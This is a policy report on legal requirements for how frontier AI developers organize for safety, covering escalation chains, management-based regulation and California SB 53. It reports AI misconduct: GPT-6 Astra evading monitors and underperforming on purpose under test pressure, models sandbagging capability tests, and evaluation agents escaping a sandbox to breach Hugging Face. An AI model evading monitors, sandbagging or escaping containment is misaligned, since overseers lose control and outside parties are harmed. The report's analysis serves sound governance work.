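# Requiring AI developers to organize for safety when technical alignment safeguards are not ready

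## What are organizational requirements, and what would they stand in for?

An organizational requirement, in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), is a legal duty about a developer's staff, governance and procedures. For example, a rule might require that a named safety officer be able to stop a model's release. A rule that the model must pass a proven alignment test before release would instead be a condition on the model itself. An inspector could already check whether a company has appointed the officer and whether her written powers cover releases, but couldn't administer the alignment test because no such test has been proven yet.

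Both rules aim at misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts, uses a wider definition that also counts conflicts with the intentions of users or society. It describes two ways misalignment can arise. First, a developer may train a system on an imperfect proxy for the real goal. In one experiment, systems trained on people's feedback grew more persuasive to the people checking their answers, yet the answers were no more accurate. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both systems did well on the measure their trainers were watching, which is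 a large part of why a trustworthy test is hard to build.

Technical safeguards are measures that developers apply to a model or its computing environment, such as a training method, a monitor or a limit on what the model can access. Organizational requirements govern the people who choose, apply and sometimes overrule those safeguards. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (each law sets its own threshold). Most of these requirements are what scholars call management-based regulation, in which a firm must analyze its own hazards and plan against them.

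### The four measures

Developers adopted versions of these measures before any law required them to. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are written policies on how each company assesses and handles severe risks from its models. Most of the examples below come from this comparison by METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, and reflect the policies as of December 2025.

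Rules on safety teams specify how many people work on safety, whom they report to and what they can block. The critical power is stop authority, which allows a named person or body to halt a training run, internal use or a release. Anthropic's policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer charged with reducing catastrophic risk, and NVIDIA described separate risk teams with authority to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions.

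Board oversight makes directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, responsible for knowing about severe risks and acting on them. Magic, a small developer of coding models, promised its board a quarterly report on its progress in carrying out its policy. Naver, a Korean internet company, went further and gave its board or the board's risk committee the final decision on escalated risks.

A duty to document alignment research would require a developer to record what it has tried against misalignment, what the results were and which problems remain unsolved. OpenAI's framework commits the company to a related practice of recording the reports sent to its internal safety advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning.

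An escalation procedure is a written rule for who must be told about a warning sign, by when, and what happens if nobody makes a decision. Under Amazon's policy, any evaluation result above its critical threshold goes to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The passage of the policy that METR quotes sets no deadline for telling them.

All twelve frameworks had accountability provisions, while nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. Companies were evidently more willing to specify who is responsible than when they would stop. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires some of this by law. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes similar measures, but it is voluntary, and developers may sign it to help them comply with the EU's AI Act.

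### How mature the technical safeguards are

The argument for regulating the organization starts from the premise that no alignment safeguard is mature enough to mandate by law. More precisely, no technique that a legislature could require today would give reasonable assurance that an advanced model will pursue the aims its developer intends. A legislature could still require imperfect techniques, and for some of them that may be sensible.

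On that narrower claim the evidence is fairly strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research published before December 2025, calls alignment an "open scientific problem". Its review of individual safeguards finds real uses for most of them, and a serious limit on each:

| Safeguard | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the kinds of answer they rate highly | Raters make mistakes, and models can learn to flatter or mislead them |
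| Chain-of-thought monitoring | A monitor reads the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers | The text can be unreliable, and training a model to write harmless-looking reasoning can teach it to mislead |
| Monitoring of internal computation | Tools look inside the network for signs of deception | Current methods lack robustness |
| Formal verification | Researchers prove mathematically that a model meets a safety condition | Proofs assume that real use matches the test conditions, and the methods do not scale to large models |
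| Sandboxing | The developer cuts an agent off from outside systems | The agent cannot do work that needs those systems |

Alignment is hard to test partly because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. An alignment test required by law would have to work even if the model recognizes it as a test.

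Chain-of-thought monitoring would arguably have been the easiest safeguard for a regulator to write into a rule, because it produces plain text that an outsider can read. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called it valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controls its own reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information into it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

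Those results came largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, and they do not show that Astra is misaligned. OpenAI judges it better aligned than Sol. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior, and the company saw no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning text. But to the extent that flags rely on what a model writes in its reasoning, a drop in flags is harder to interpret when the model has also become less likely to write anything incriminating. A law that made this monitoring the required safeguard in 2025 would have relied on a method that became somewhat less effective within about a year.

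One could answer that the law should protect the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so that more of the work can happen without written reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared the precedent more than Astra itself, because other companies might extend the technique until models reason in ways no human can follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would be a technical rule, and perhaps a feasible one. It would preserve a way to look for misalignment, but it would not establish that a given model is free of it.

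*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study largely from Anthropic, gives more reason to doubt the premise. It tested AI agents on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief), power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards). Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator. It then read the other agents' findings and tried again, repeating the process for up to 48 hours.

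The evaluator calculated, for each of three to five benchmarks, how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

It then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero overall. For each of the ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best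 of roughly 150 attempts. In a final experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on an automated behavioral audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had full alignment training.

This is a substantial result. A regulator could now plausibly require developers to measure and reduce a list of known failures, but that is still far from a proven alignment test. The methods reduced the failures without eliminating them, and the main experiments used models of roughly two to seven billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Chen and colleagues describe their benchmarks as proxies for misalignment in real use, and they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. New or rare failures have no benchmark for an automated researcher to improve against, and failures that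 appear only over days of autonomous work would take far longer to study.

They also found that when the agents optimized against a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. A law that set a single official test would likewise risk producing models that pass the test but are otherwise little changed.

Handing the harder research to AI agents would not clearly close the gap either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated work on it may contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. The developer would then wrongly believe it had succeeded, even if no agent had sabotaged the work. The Anthropic study largely avoids this problem because it measured success with benchmarks fixed in advance, but for the same reason its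 results don't cover failures nobody has characterized. The premise that technical safeguards are not ready still holds for unknown failures and for guarantees, but it is weaker than it was a year ago for familiar, measurable failures.

### Substitute, bridge or complement

If the alignment test is unavailable, the safety officer might substitute for it, fill in only until it is ready, or remain permanently to work alongside it. These roles make different demands on her.

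The hardest role for an organizational requirement is to substitute for a technical rule, because it must then provide the same protection. An officer with the power to stop a release learns about a model mostly from her company's own tests and monitors. If the model can evade them, her power doesn't protect against the dangers she cannot see unless she may refuse a release because the evidence of safety is too thin, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

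Organizational requirements that serve as a bridge are temporary, so the rule should specify what would end them, such as a technical standard that regulators have tested and adopted. Documented research matters most here, because regulators writing such a standard need to know what several developers have tried and what failed. However, nobody can promise when the science will be ready. The wait may be short for well-characterized failures, but for others a "temporary" rule could last indefinitely and reduce the pressure to develop anything better.

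The case for keeping organizational requirements as a permanent complement to technical safeguards is that companies must still choose to use those safeguards. OpenAI put Astra through what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation before internal use. The evaluation is technical, but the company decides whether to enforce the block and can lift it when a deadline approaches. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are "not enough without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". Their executive summary presents this as the view of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, but does not give a count of the incidents. If they are right, organizational failings are already allowing preventable incidents,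 and progress in alignment research alone would not fix that.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) already proposed that frontier developers both adopt state-of-the-art alignment techniques and set up internal governance, such as internal audit, a unit independent of management that checks controls and reports to the board. The paper listed these separately and called such practices nascent. Of the three roles, the complement is the easiest to defend, because the organization only has to use its instruments properly, not detect problems they miss.

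### What would count as success

Whichever of these roles a requirement plays, it works if developers train, use or release fewer dangerous models than they would without it. A model is dangerous here if it could cause severe harm if misaligned and lacks adequate safeguards to prevent that harm. Training and internal use count as well as release, because a misaligned model with access to the company's code and computers can do harm there long before any customer sees it.

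The difficult part is comparing organizational requirements with having no rule. Every framework in METR's comparison already had accountability provisions, so a law that merely required them would have changed little for those twelve companies on its first day. To have an effect, the law would have to add to those provisions or hold a company to a promise it would otherwise have dropped. An organization chart would not be evidence of such an effect, but it would be telling if an officer halted a training run, a board delayed an internal deployment, or a release went ahead only after safeguards were added, and the person who insisted would have lacked the power to do so without the law.

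The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on whether AI risk management practices work in practice, partly because developers and governments collect few incident reports. For now, the objection that alignment tests are unproven therefore also applies to organizational requirements, such as appointing a safety officer.

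## How could a rule about management lower the risk of misalignment?

Evidence on whether organizational requirements work in AI may be scarce, but *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) offers a developed theory of when they should work, based on American rules on food safety, chemical accidents and toxic pollution. The theory fits misalignment well in most respects, but it fits badly where it relies on firms knowing how to control their own hazards.

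### Three places to intervene

Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by whether they target a firm's planning, its actions or the resulting outputs, which include harm to bystanders as well as goods for sale. Technology-based rules target actions by specifying which equipment or steps the firm must use. Performance-based rules target outputs by setting a result that the firm must reach or avoid, but let it choose how. Management-based rules target planning by requiring the firm to look for its own hazards, choose controls for them and keep checking that the controls work.

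A regulator worried about bacteria in meat, for example, could order every plant to install a certain kind of refrigerator or cap the amount of *Salmonella* in the product. The US Department of Agriculture did set *Salmonella* limits in 1996, but its main rule requires each plant to map its own process, find the points where it can control contamination, choose a limit for each point and record whether production stayed within it. Testing the finished meat would not be enough on its own, because laboratories test only a limited number of samples and plants sometimes have to ship before the results come back.

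An AI regulator has the same options. It could require a particular training method, or cap how often a model deceives users in an official test. Or it could require the developer to work out how its own models might become misaligned, decide in advance how to respond to each warning sign, and name the person who makes the decision.

According to Coglianese and Lazer, a rule about planning can change what comes out of a factory because firms otherwise search too little for hazards. Searching costs money, and they expect to gain little from it. A firm forced by law to search may find problems it wants to fix for its own sake. If a fix would cost the firm more than it gains, a duty to plan is not enough. In their model, the firm then carries out the plan only if the expected penalty for shelving it is large enough. AI developers probably face both situations. They want models that behave as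 intended, since customers will not pay for ones that don't, but they bear only part of the harm when a model damages someone else.

### Where misalignment falls on the grid

To choose among the instruments, Coglianese and Lazer ask how much it costs government to measure the outcome it cares about, or something that tracks that outcome closely. Carbon dioxide is easy in this respect, because a regulator can calculate a plant's emissions from what goes into it. They also ask how alike the regulated firms are, both compared with one another and over time. If all the firms use the same stable technology, government can study it once and prescribe the best version. The answers give a grid:

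| | Firms are alike and techniques are stable | Firms differ or techniques change |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome is cheap to measure** | Technology-based or performance-based rules | Performance-based rules |
| **Outcome is costly to measure** | Technology-based rules | Management-based rules |

Management-based rules suit problems where government can neither check the result nor say which technique is best. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the theoretical case for these rules is strong there, other things being equal, but they don't claim the rules are guaranteed to work. The regulator still has to make firms take the public's goal seriously when they plan and then carry out the plan.

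Misalignment is mostly hard to measure, since no proven alignment test exists. The worst outcomes are also rare, as with chemical accidents, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety.

No input predicts misalignment the way that fuel predicts carbon dioxide. Legislators have favored the computing power used in training as a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, give a counterexample. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in Senate Bill 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024. Even a perfect computing threshold would track what a model can do, not whether it pursues the aims its developer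 intended.

It is harder to say how alike the firms are. The federal rule on chemical accidents that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 facilities of very different kinds. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and they copy one another quickly. After OpenAI released o1, which spends time reasoning before it answers, nearly all its competitors adopted the approach. So at any given moment, frontier developers probably resemble each other more than meat plants do.

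Change over time puts them on the right-hand side of the grid. A detailed training rule written in early 2024 would have barely covered the reasoning models that arrived that autumn. The case for management-based rules in frontier AI therefore depends heavily on how fast techniques change, and it would weaken if they settled down.

Because there are few companies, a regulator could also afford a stricter version of the approach, in which it reviews every plan before a company acts on it. Coglianese and Lazer note that this kind of review becomes prohibitively expensive when an agency has many sites to oversee and few resources. An agency overseeing ten companies would not have that problem, although it would still need staff who could judge the plans.

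Coglianese has since applied the theory to AI, with a different emphasis. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue mainly that fixed rules are poorly suited to AI because it is so varied. AI tools differ in their architecture, training data and uses, and their harms range from car crashes to biased hiring. They compare a fixed rule to a guardrail, which protects drivers only along a road already mapped, and a management-based rule to a leash, which leaves room to explore but requires a person to hold the other end. Under a management-based rule, developers would have to document a system's goals, identify its possible failures, test it adversarially and revise their controls in a continuing cycle.

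Much of Coglianese and Crum's case for management-based regulation concerns AI in general, but one part applies directly to misalignment. They distinguish between a firm with malevolent goals, a well-meaning firm that trains its tool toward the wrong objective, and a tool that defies both the firm and the regulator. Misalignment covers the last two. They argue that where harms are ill-defined or hidden, management-based regulation is valuable and often "the only practical option", because it can make firms define the harms more clearly and scan for a broad range of them.

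That claim is persuasive for failures nobody has characterized, but too strong for familiar ones such as sycophancy, which existing benchmarks can measure. Coglianese and Lazer say that regulators can apply their analysis to separate parts of a problem. The sensible reading of the grid therefore combines measured limits on known failures with management duties for the rest. Coglianese and Crum accept such combinations, suggesting for example that a rule might require chatbots to direct users who ask about self-harm to a crisis line.

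Performance limits would still need a number, and Coglianese points out in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review) that somebody must decide how safe is safe enough. He also warns that firms may take management duties seriously at first but later let their assessments become rote paperwork.

### When the developer does not know the remedy

Coglianese and Lazer assume, for the sake of analysis, that firms can generally work out how to achieve a desired outcome more easily than government can. This assumption is reasonable for meat processing, because meat processors know their own production lines and the ways to control bacteria are well established.

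The assumption is only that developers know more than the government, and in that narrow sense it holds for misalignment too. A developer has the model, the training data and the records of what the model did, while a regulator has only what the developer hands over. But the developer may still not know enough to prevent misalignment. If nobody can make an advanced model reliably pursue the intended aims, a developer required to plan will produce the best plan available, but that plan may be poor.

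Developers' documents suggest that the gap is wide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written policies of twelve companies. Nine scored 0% on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. Measures against loss of control were the weakest part of the companies' plans for treating risks, with a median score of 6%. Because these scores measure only written commitments, they don't show whether a company doesn't know what to do or would rather not commit to it. A management-based rule could address reluctance to commit, but it cannot give companies knowledge they lack.

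Research indicates that some of the knowledge is missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how to systematically identify events that have no historical precedent. It also asks how to judge controls that have no long record of use, and reports that experts lack consensus on the answer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that engineers in other fields derive safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI does not yet have. A food inspector can compare a plant's plan with accepted practice, but an AI inspector would have much less to compare a plan with and might struggle to tell a serious plan from one that is only well written.

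A developer that knows about a hazard may still hide it. Coglianese and Lazer observe that the hazards only an insider could find are also the ones an insider can most easily conceal. A food processor has little to gain from recording a danger that inspectors would never spot, particularly if it is expensive to fix. An AI developer that discovers a disturbing tendency in its most valuable model has similarly little to gain from recording it.

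Still, the theory partly holds, because a developer always knows some ways to reduce the danger. It can decline to train a larger model, keep the current one away from sensitive systems or postpone a release. To use these options well, it has to recognize when the evidence of safety is inadequate, which is difficult but easier than solving alignment.

### Why regulate the developer as a whole

A legislature that wants developers to plan must also decide which companies the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend entity-based regulation, in which a law applies to a company because of the company's own characteristics. Their illustrative trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. The law would then address the company's risky activities together, including those that involve no particular model. "Entity-based" describes which companies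 a rule covers and how broadly it applies to their activities, while "management-based" describes what the rule requires. A legislature could adopt either approach without the other, but most organizational requirements for frontier developers combine them.

They argue that laws regulating how people use AI come too late to prevent misalignment, because a model acquires its dangerous tendencies during training. Users generally cannot detect these tendencies and may be among the victims, so it would make little sense to rely on them to prevent harms such as a model defrauding its own users.

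Laws that regulate individual models cover training, but developers constantly adjust and combine models, so it is hard to say when a "new" one exists and a new duty begins. A legislature might instead apply its rules only to models with demonstrated dangerous properties, such as a robust tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward ignorance, because a developer that never tested for deception would never trigger the rules. A spending threshold avoids that incentive because a company cannot escape it by running fewer tests.

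Some risks also come from the company rather than from any one model. A developer might quietly abolish an internal safety committee, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might use a misaligned model to train the next one or to monitor its own security, and so spread the misalignment through everything it builds. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug that has already shipped usually does not change this way, which helps explain why drug regulation focuses on the product.

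Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries, and reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such structures. They concede that they have no very good answer to the problem of dangerous models from smaller companies. If powerful capabilities spread widely, rules for the largest spenders will miss many of these models.

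Their argument supports a rule that covers the developer, but it does not show that any particular duty would make the developer safer. They mention one possibility, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, without endorsing it. To judge whether such an officer would help, we need to trace what happens after something goes wrong.

### From warning sign to remedy

An organizational requirement can stop a dangerous model only if four steps all succeed. Somebody must detect a warning sign and escalate it to a person with the power to act. That person must heed it despite the downsides, and the company must then respond with a remedy that works.

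When no technical fix exists, a company can still delay, restrict what the model can reach, or abandon the project. This is the main reason to think that organizational requirements could help before anyone solves alignment. But delay works only if the model is securely contained in the meantime, and each of these remedies loses the company money or time, which makes the warning harder to heed.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested almost the whole chain. AI agents taking part in the company's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No person had directed them to do this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on others.

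In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation in which agents were using the message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. They took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and let the evaluations resume on July 7. The next day agents regained internet access by another route, and between July 11 and July 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

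People or tools at OpenAI detected something on all three occasions, so most of the failures came after detection. The May observation apparently was never escalated to the people who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. The June alert did reach people who could have recommended a halt, but they failed to heed it and decided against halting. In July the company acted, but it closed only the routes it knew about, which left the agents free to find others. Although a longer pause would have been cruder, it would not have required OpenAI to understand how the agents were getting out.

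OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing a protocol that specifies who can decide on a pause and who approves a restart. These are sensible repairs to how warnings are escalated and heeded, but OpenAI made them after the breach. A legal requirement would be valuable for getting developers to make such repairs beforehand.

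### An illustrative calculation

The chain can be written as a product of probabilities. Let $d$ be the chance that the developer detects a warning sign in a dangerous case, $e$ the chance that someone escalates a detected sign, $h$ the chance that decision-makers heed an escalated one, and $r$ the chance that the remedy works once they act:

$$P(\text{stopped}) = d \times e \times h \times r$$

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. In this example, the rule improves escalation and heeding but does not change detection or remedies.

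| Situation | Detection | Escalation | Heeding | Remedy | Dangerous cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible signs, no rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 7% |
| Visible signs, with the rule | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 22.4% |
| Mostly hidden signs, no rule | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| Mostly hidden signs, with the rule | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.24% |

The rule makes the developer 3.2 times as likely to stop a dangerous case, whether the signs are visible or hidden. Out of 1,000 dangerous cases, it stops another 154 when the signs are visible and the developer detects half the cases, but only about 15 when the signs are hidden and the developer detects 5%. With hidden signs, the developer could stop no more than 5% of cases even if it escalated, heeded and remedied every one it detected.

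The calculation treats the links as separate, but a rule that strengthens one may weaken another. Suppose a law requires staff to report every anomaly, and escalation rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the extra reports make managers more dismissive, so that heeding falls from 0.4 to 0.25, the developer still stops 7% of visible cases, the same share as before the law.

The simple version also gives the developer only one chance, while OpenAI had at least three. With visible signs and no rule, three independent chances at 7% each would raise the overall figure to about 20%. Under the rule, three at 22.4% each would raise it to about 53%. Real chances are seldom independent, because the same team with the same blind spots often handles all of them. But repeated warnings still help a well-run organization more than the simple version implies.

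Finally, the chain starts with a dangerous case that already exists, but good planning might prevent some cases from arising. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. OpenAI concluded that agents facing seemingly impossible tasks had turned to increasingly risky strategies. A developer that had to analyze such hazards in advance might have removed those tasks or given the agents an acceptable way to give up. However, a hazard analysis written in the spring could well have missed the problem.

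### Models that hide their aims

The low-detection rows matter because a misaligned model might conceal its aims. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan described the evidence for this as preliminary. Experiments had suggested that models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, but researchers disagreed about whether the results predicted behavior outside the laboratory. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra could evade internal monitors when testers pushed it to do so, which shows that the model has some of the ability it would need to conceal its aims but not that it is inclined to.

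If models do come to hide their aims, the measures that are easiest to write into law, such as giving someone the authority to stop a model's development or release, will help least, because people have to notice a problem before they can act on it.

The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence about this situation, because the agents were fairly open in the reasoning text they wrote. One described the attack as arguably unauthorized. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring such text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but it is the company's own estimate, and the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. The estimate also does not show how the system would perform against a model that kept its intentions out of the text.

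A model that hides its aims may still act in ways that can be detected. The June alert came from a cybersecurity tool that detected unusual network activity without interpreting the agents' aims. Such monitoring could catch a deceptive model once it started doing something prohibited. It would not catch a model that behaved well until it had an opportunity to cause serious harm, or one that did damage through work that looked legitimate.

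### Whether better-funded teams can detect more

A rule that gives safety teams more people and computing power might raise detection itself, depending on why detection is low. One can think of detection as coverage, the share of dangerous activity that anyone monitors, multiplied by sensitivity, the chance that monitoring flags that activity as dangerous.

Money can raise monitoring coverage fairly reliably. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitored reasoning text mainly in models that its staff used for coding, and had paid less attention to research workloads like those involved in the breach. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model responsible, it found that severe forms of unauthorized communication between agents had become more common as the run progressed. The evidence was in OpenAI's records, and a larger monitoring program might have found it in time.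 OpenAI has since said that it will devote significantly more computing power to monitoring.

Sensitivity is harder to increase with spending. Suppose a developer monitors half of its activity and recognizes 10% of the danger it monitors, which gives the detection rate of 0.05. Monitoring everything would double that to 0.1, and with the better escalation and heeding in the table, the developer would stop about 4.5% of dangerous cases. To stop more through detection, it would then need better methods. A law can fund research into those, but the research may not succeed. For models that hide their aims, sensitivity probably limits detection more than coverage does.

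A badly designed rule could make developers less likely to find problems. If discovering a problem exposes a developer to penalties and missing it does not, the rule strengthens the incentive, identified by Coglianese and Lazer, to leave hazards hidden. A legislature would do better to penalize developers for failing to look for problems, or for failing to act on the ones they find, than for finding them.

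The alternative is to rely less on detection and require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe before they train, use or release it. Weak evidence would then be a reason to stop. Such a rule would also block some harmless models, and regulators would have to say how much evidence is enough. That brings back part of the measurement problem that led them to regulate management, but they can recognize plainly inadequate evidence without a test that proves a model safe.

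## What do laws and agreements already require developers to organize?

Most existing AI safety law requires a developer to write down how it manages severe risks and then follow what it wrote. Very little of it requires positive evidence that a model is safe.

Duties to organize for safety vary in strength. A law could require a company only to disclose whether it has a safety officer, or to appoint one without specifying the officer's powers. It could also require the company to give the officer the powers its own policy describes, or set minimum powers and resources, such as the authority to halt any release and a staff of at least twenty. The laws passed so far mostly hold companies to their own policies, and they set hardly any minimums.

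### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The main organizational duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

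California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for handling catastrophic risk (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, only one of which concerns how the company is run: "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

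Two of the other subjects directly concern misalignment. The company must describe how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A framework can leave out misalignment that falls below these thresholds.

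This lets the company decide almost everything about its safety team. A developer could meet the requirement to describe its governance practices whether it had a department of two hundred people with a veto over releases or a single adviser with no veto. The company must explain how it reviews a model before release, but it doesn't have to give anyone the power to block the release. The list of subjects it must cover does not include the decision to start or continue a training run.

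SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In these summaries, developers report their conclusions about their models rather than what they tried in order to address misalignment. The law does not mention documented alignment research.

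SB 53 is firmest on escalation, where it sets a minimum that applies regardless of what a large developer commits to in its framework. The developer must have a process through which certain employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It must update the reporting employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

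The minimum is modest, however. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can use the channel. If one of them at OpenAI had used it in late May 2026 to report that agents were communicating through an improvised message board, the company could have waited until late August to tell its directors. By then, about six weeks would have passed since the agents broke into Hugging Face. The report might not have qualified, because a message board is not obviously a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

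### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity.

If a framework requires the safety officer to approve every release in writing, and the chief executive releases a model without that approval, the attorney general would win by showing that the framework required the officer's approval and that she never gave it. The attorney general would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that the officer had good reasons to object.

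California's law could make promises that companies had already made legally binding. Most of the frameworks that METR compared set conditions for halting a deployment. If a large developer includes such a condition in its California framework, it breaks the law by ignoring that condition.

The same mechanism also gives companies a reason to be vague. If a company promises only to "take the officer's views into account", a court would have almost no basis for finding that it broke the promise. If its escalation rule sets no deadline, it can take a month to pass on a warning without clearly violating the rule. A company could also publish a framework with modest commitments to satisfy the law and put its stronger promises in a separate document. SB 53 limits how far the two documents can diverge, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic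 risk. But it makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which might well cover a sincere promise that the company later drops.

Enforcement also depends on someone discovering the breach, and SB 53 does not require anyone to audit whether a developer follows its framework, although California has legislated separately on AI auditors. The attorney general must rely largely on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers. The law protects employees with safety responsibilities who report violations to the attorney general. This protection may be the law's most useful check on internal governance, because outsiders will rarely know that a chief executive overruled a safety officer.

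A $1 million penalty is small for large developers. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a company with $5 billion in revenue takes in that much in less than two hours. Coglianese and Lazer's model uses the expected penalty, which is smaller still because the attorney general may never learn of the violation. Several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit could do more damage than the fine. But if delaying a release would cost a company tens of millions of dollars, the fine alone gives it little reason to wait.

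The penalty of up to $1 million applies to violations of the law's transparency chapter, so it does not cover the duty to provide an anonymous reporting channel, which is in California's labor code. Enforcement of that duty depends mainly on employees, who can sue for an injunction and recover legal fees if they win.

### Rewriting the framework

A developer can also get out of a promise by changing its framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer doesn't need the state's approval for changes, and nothing prevents it from weakening the framework.

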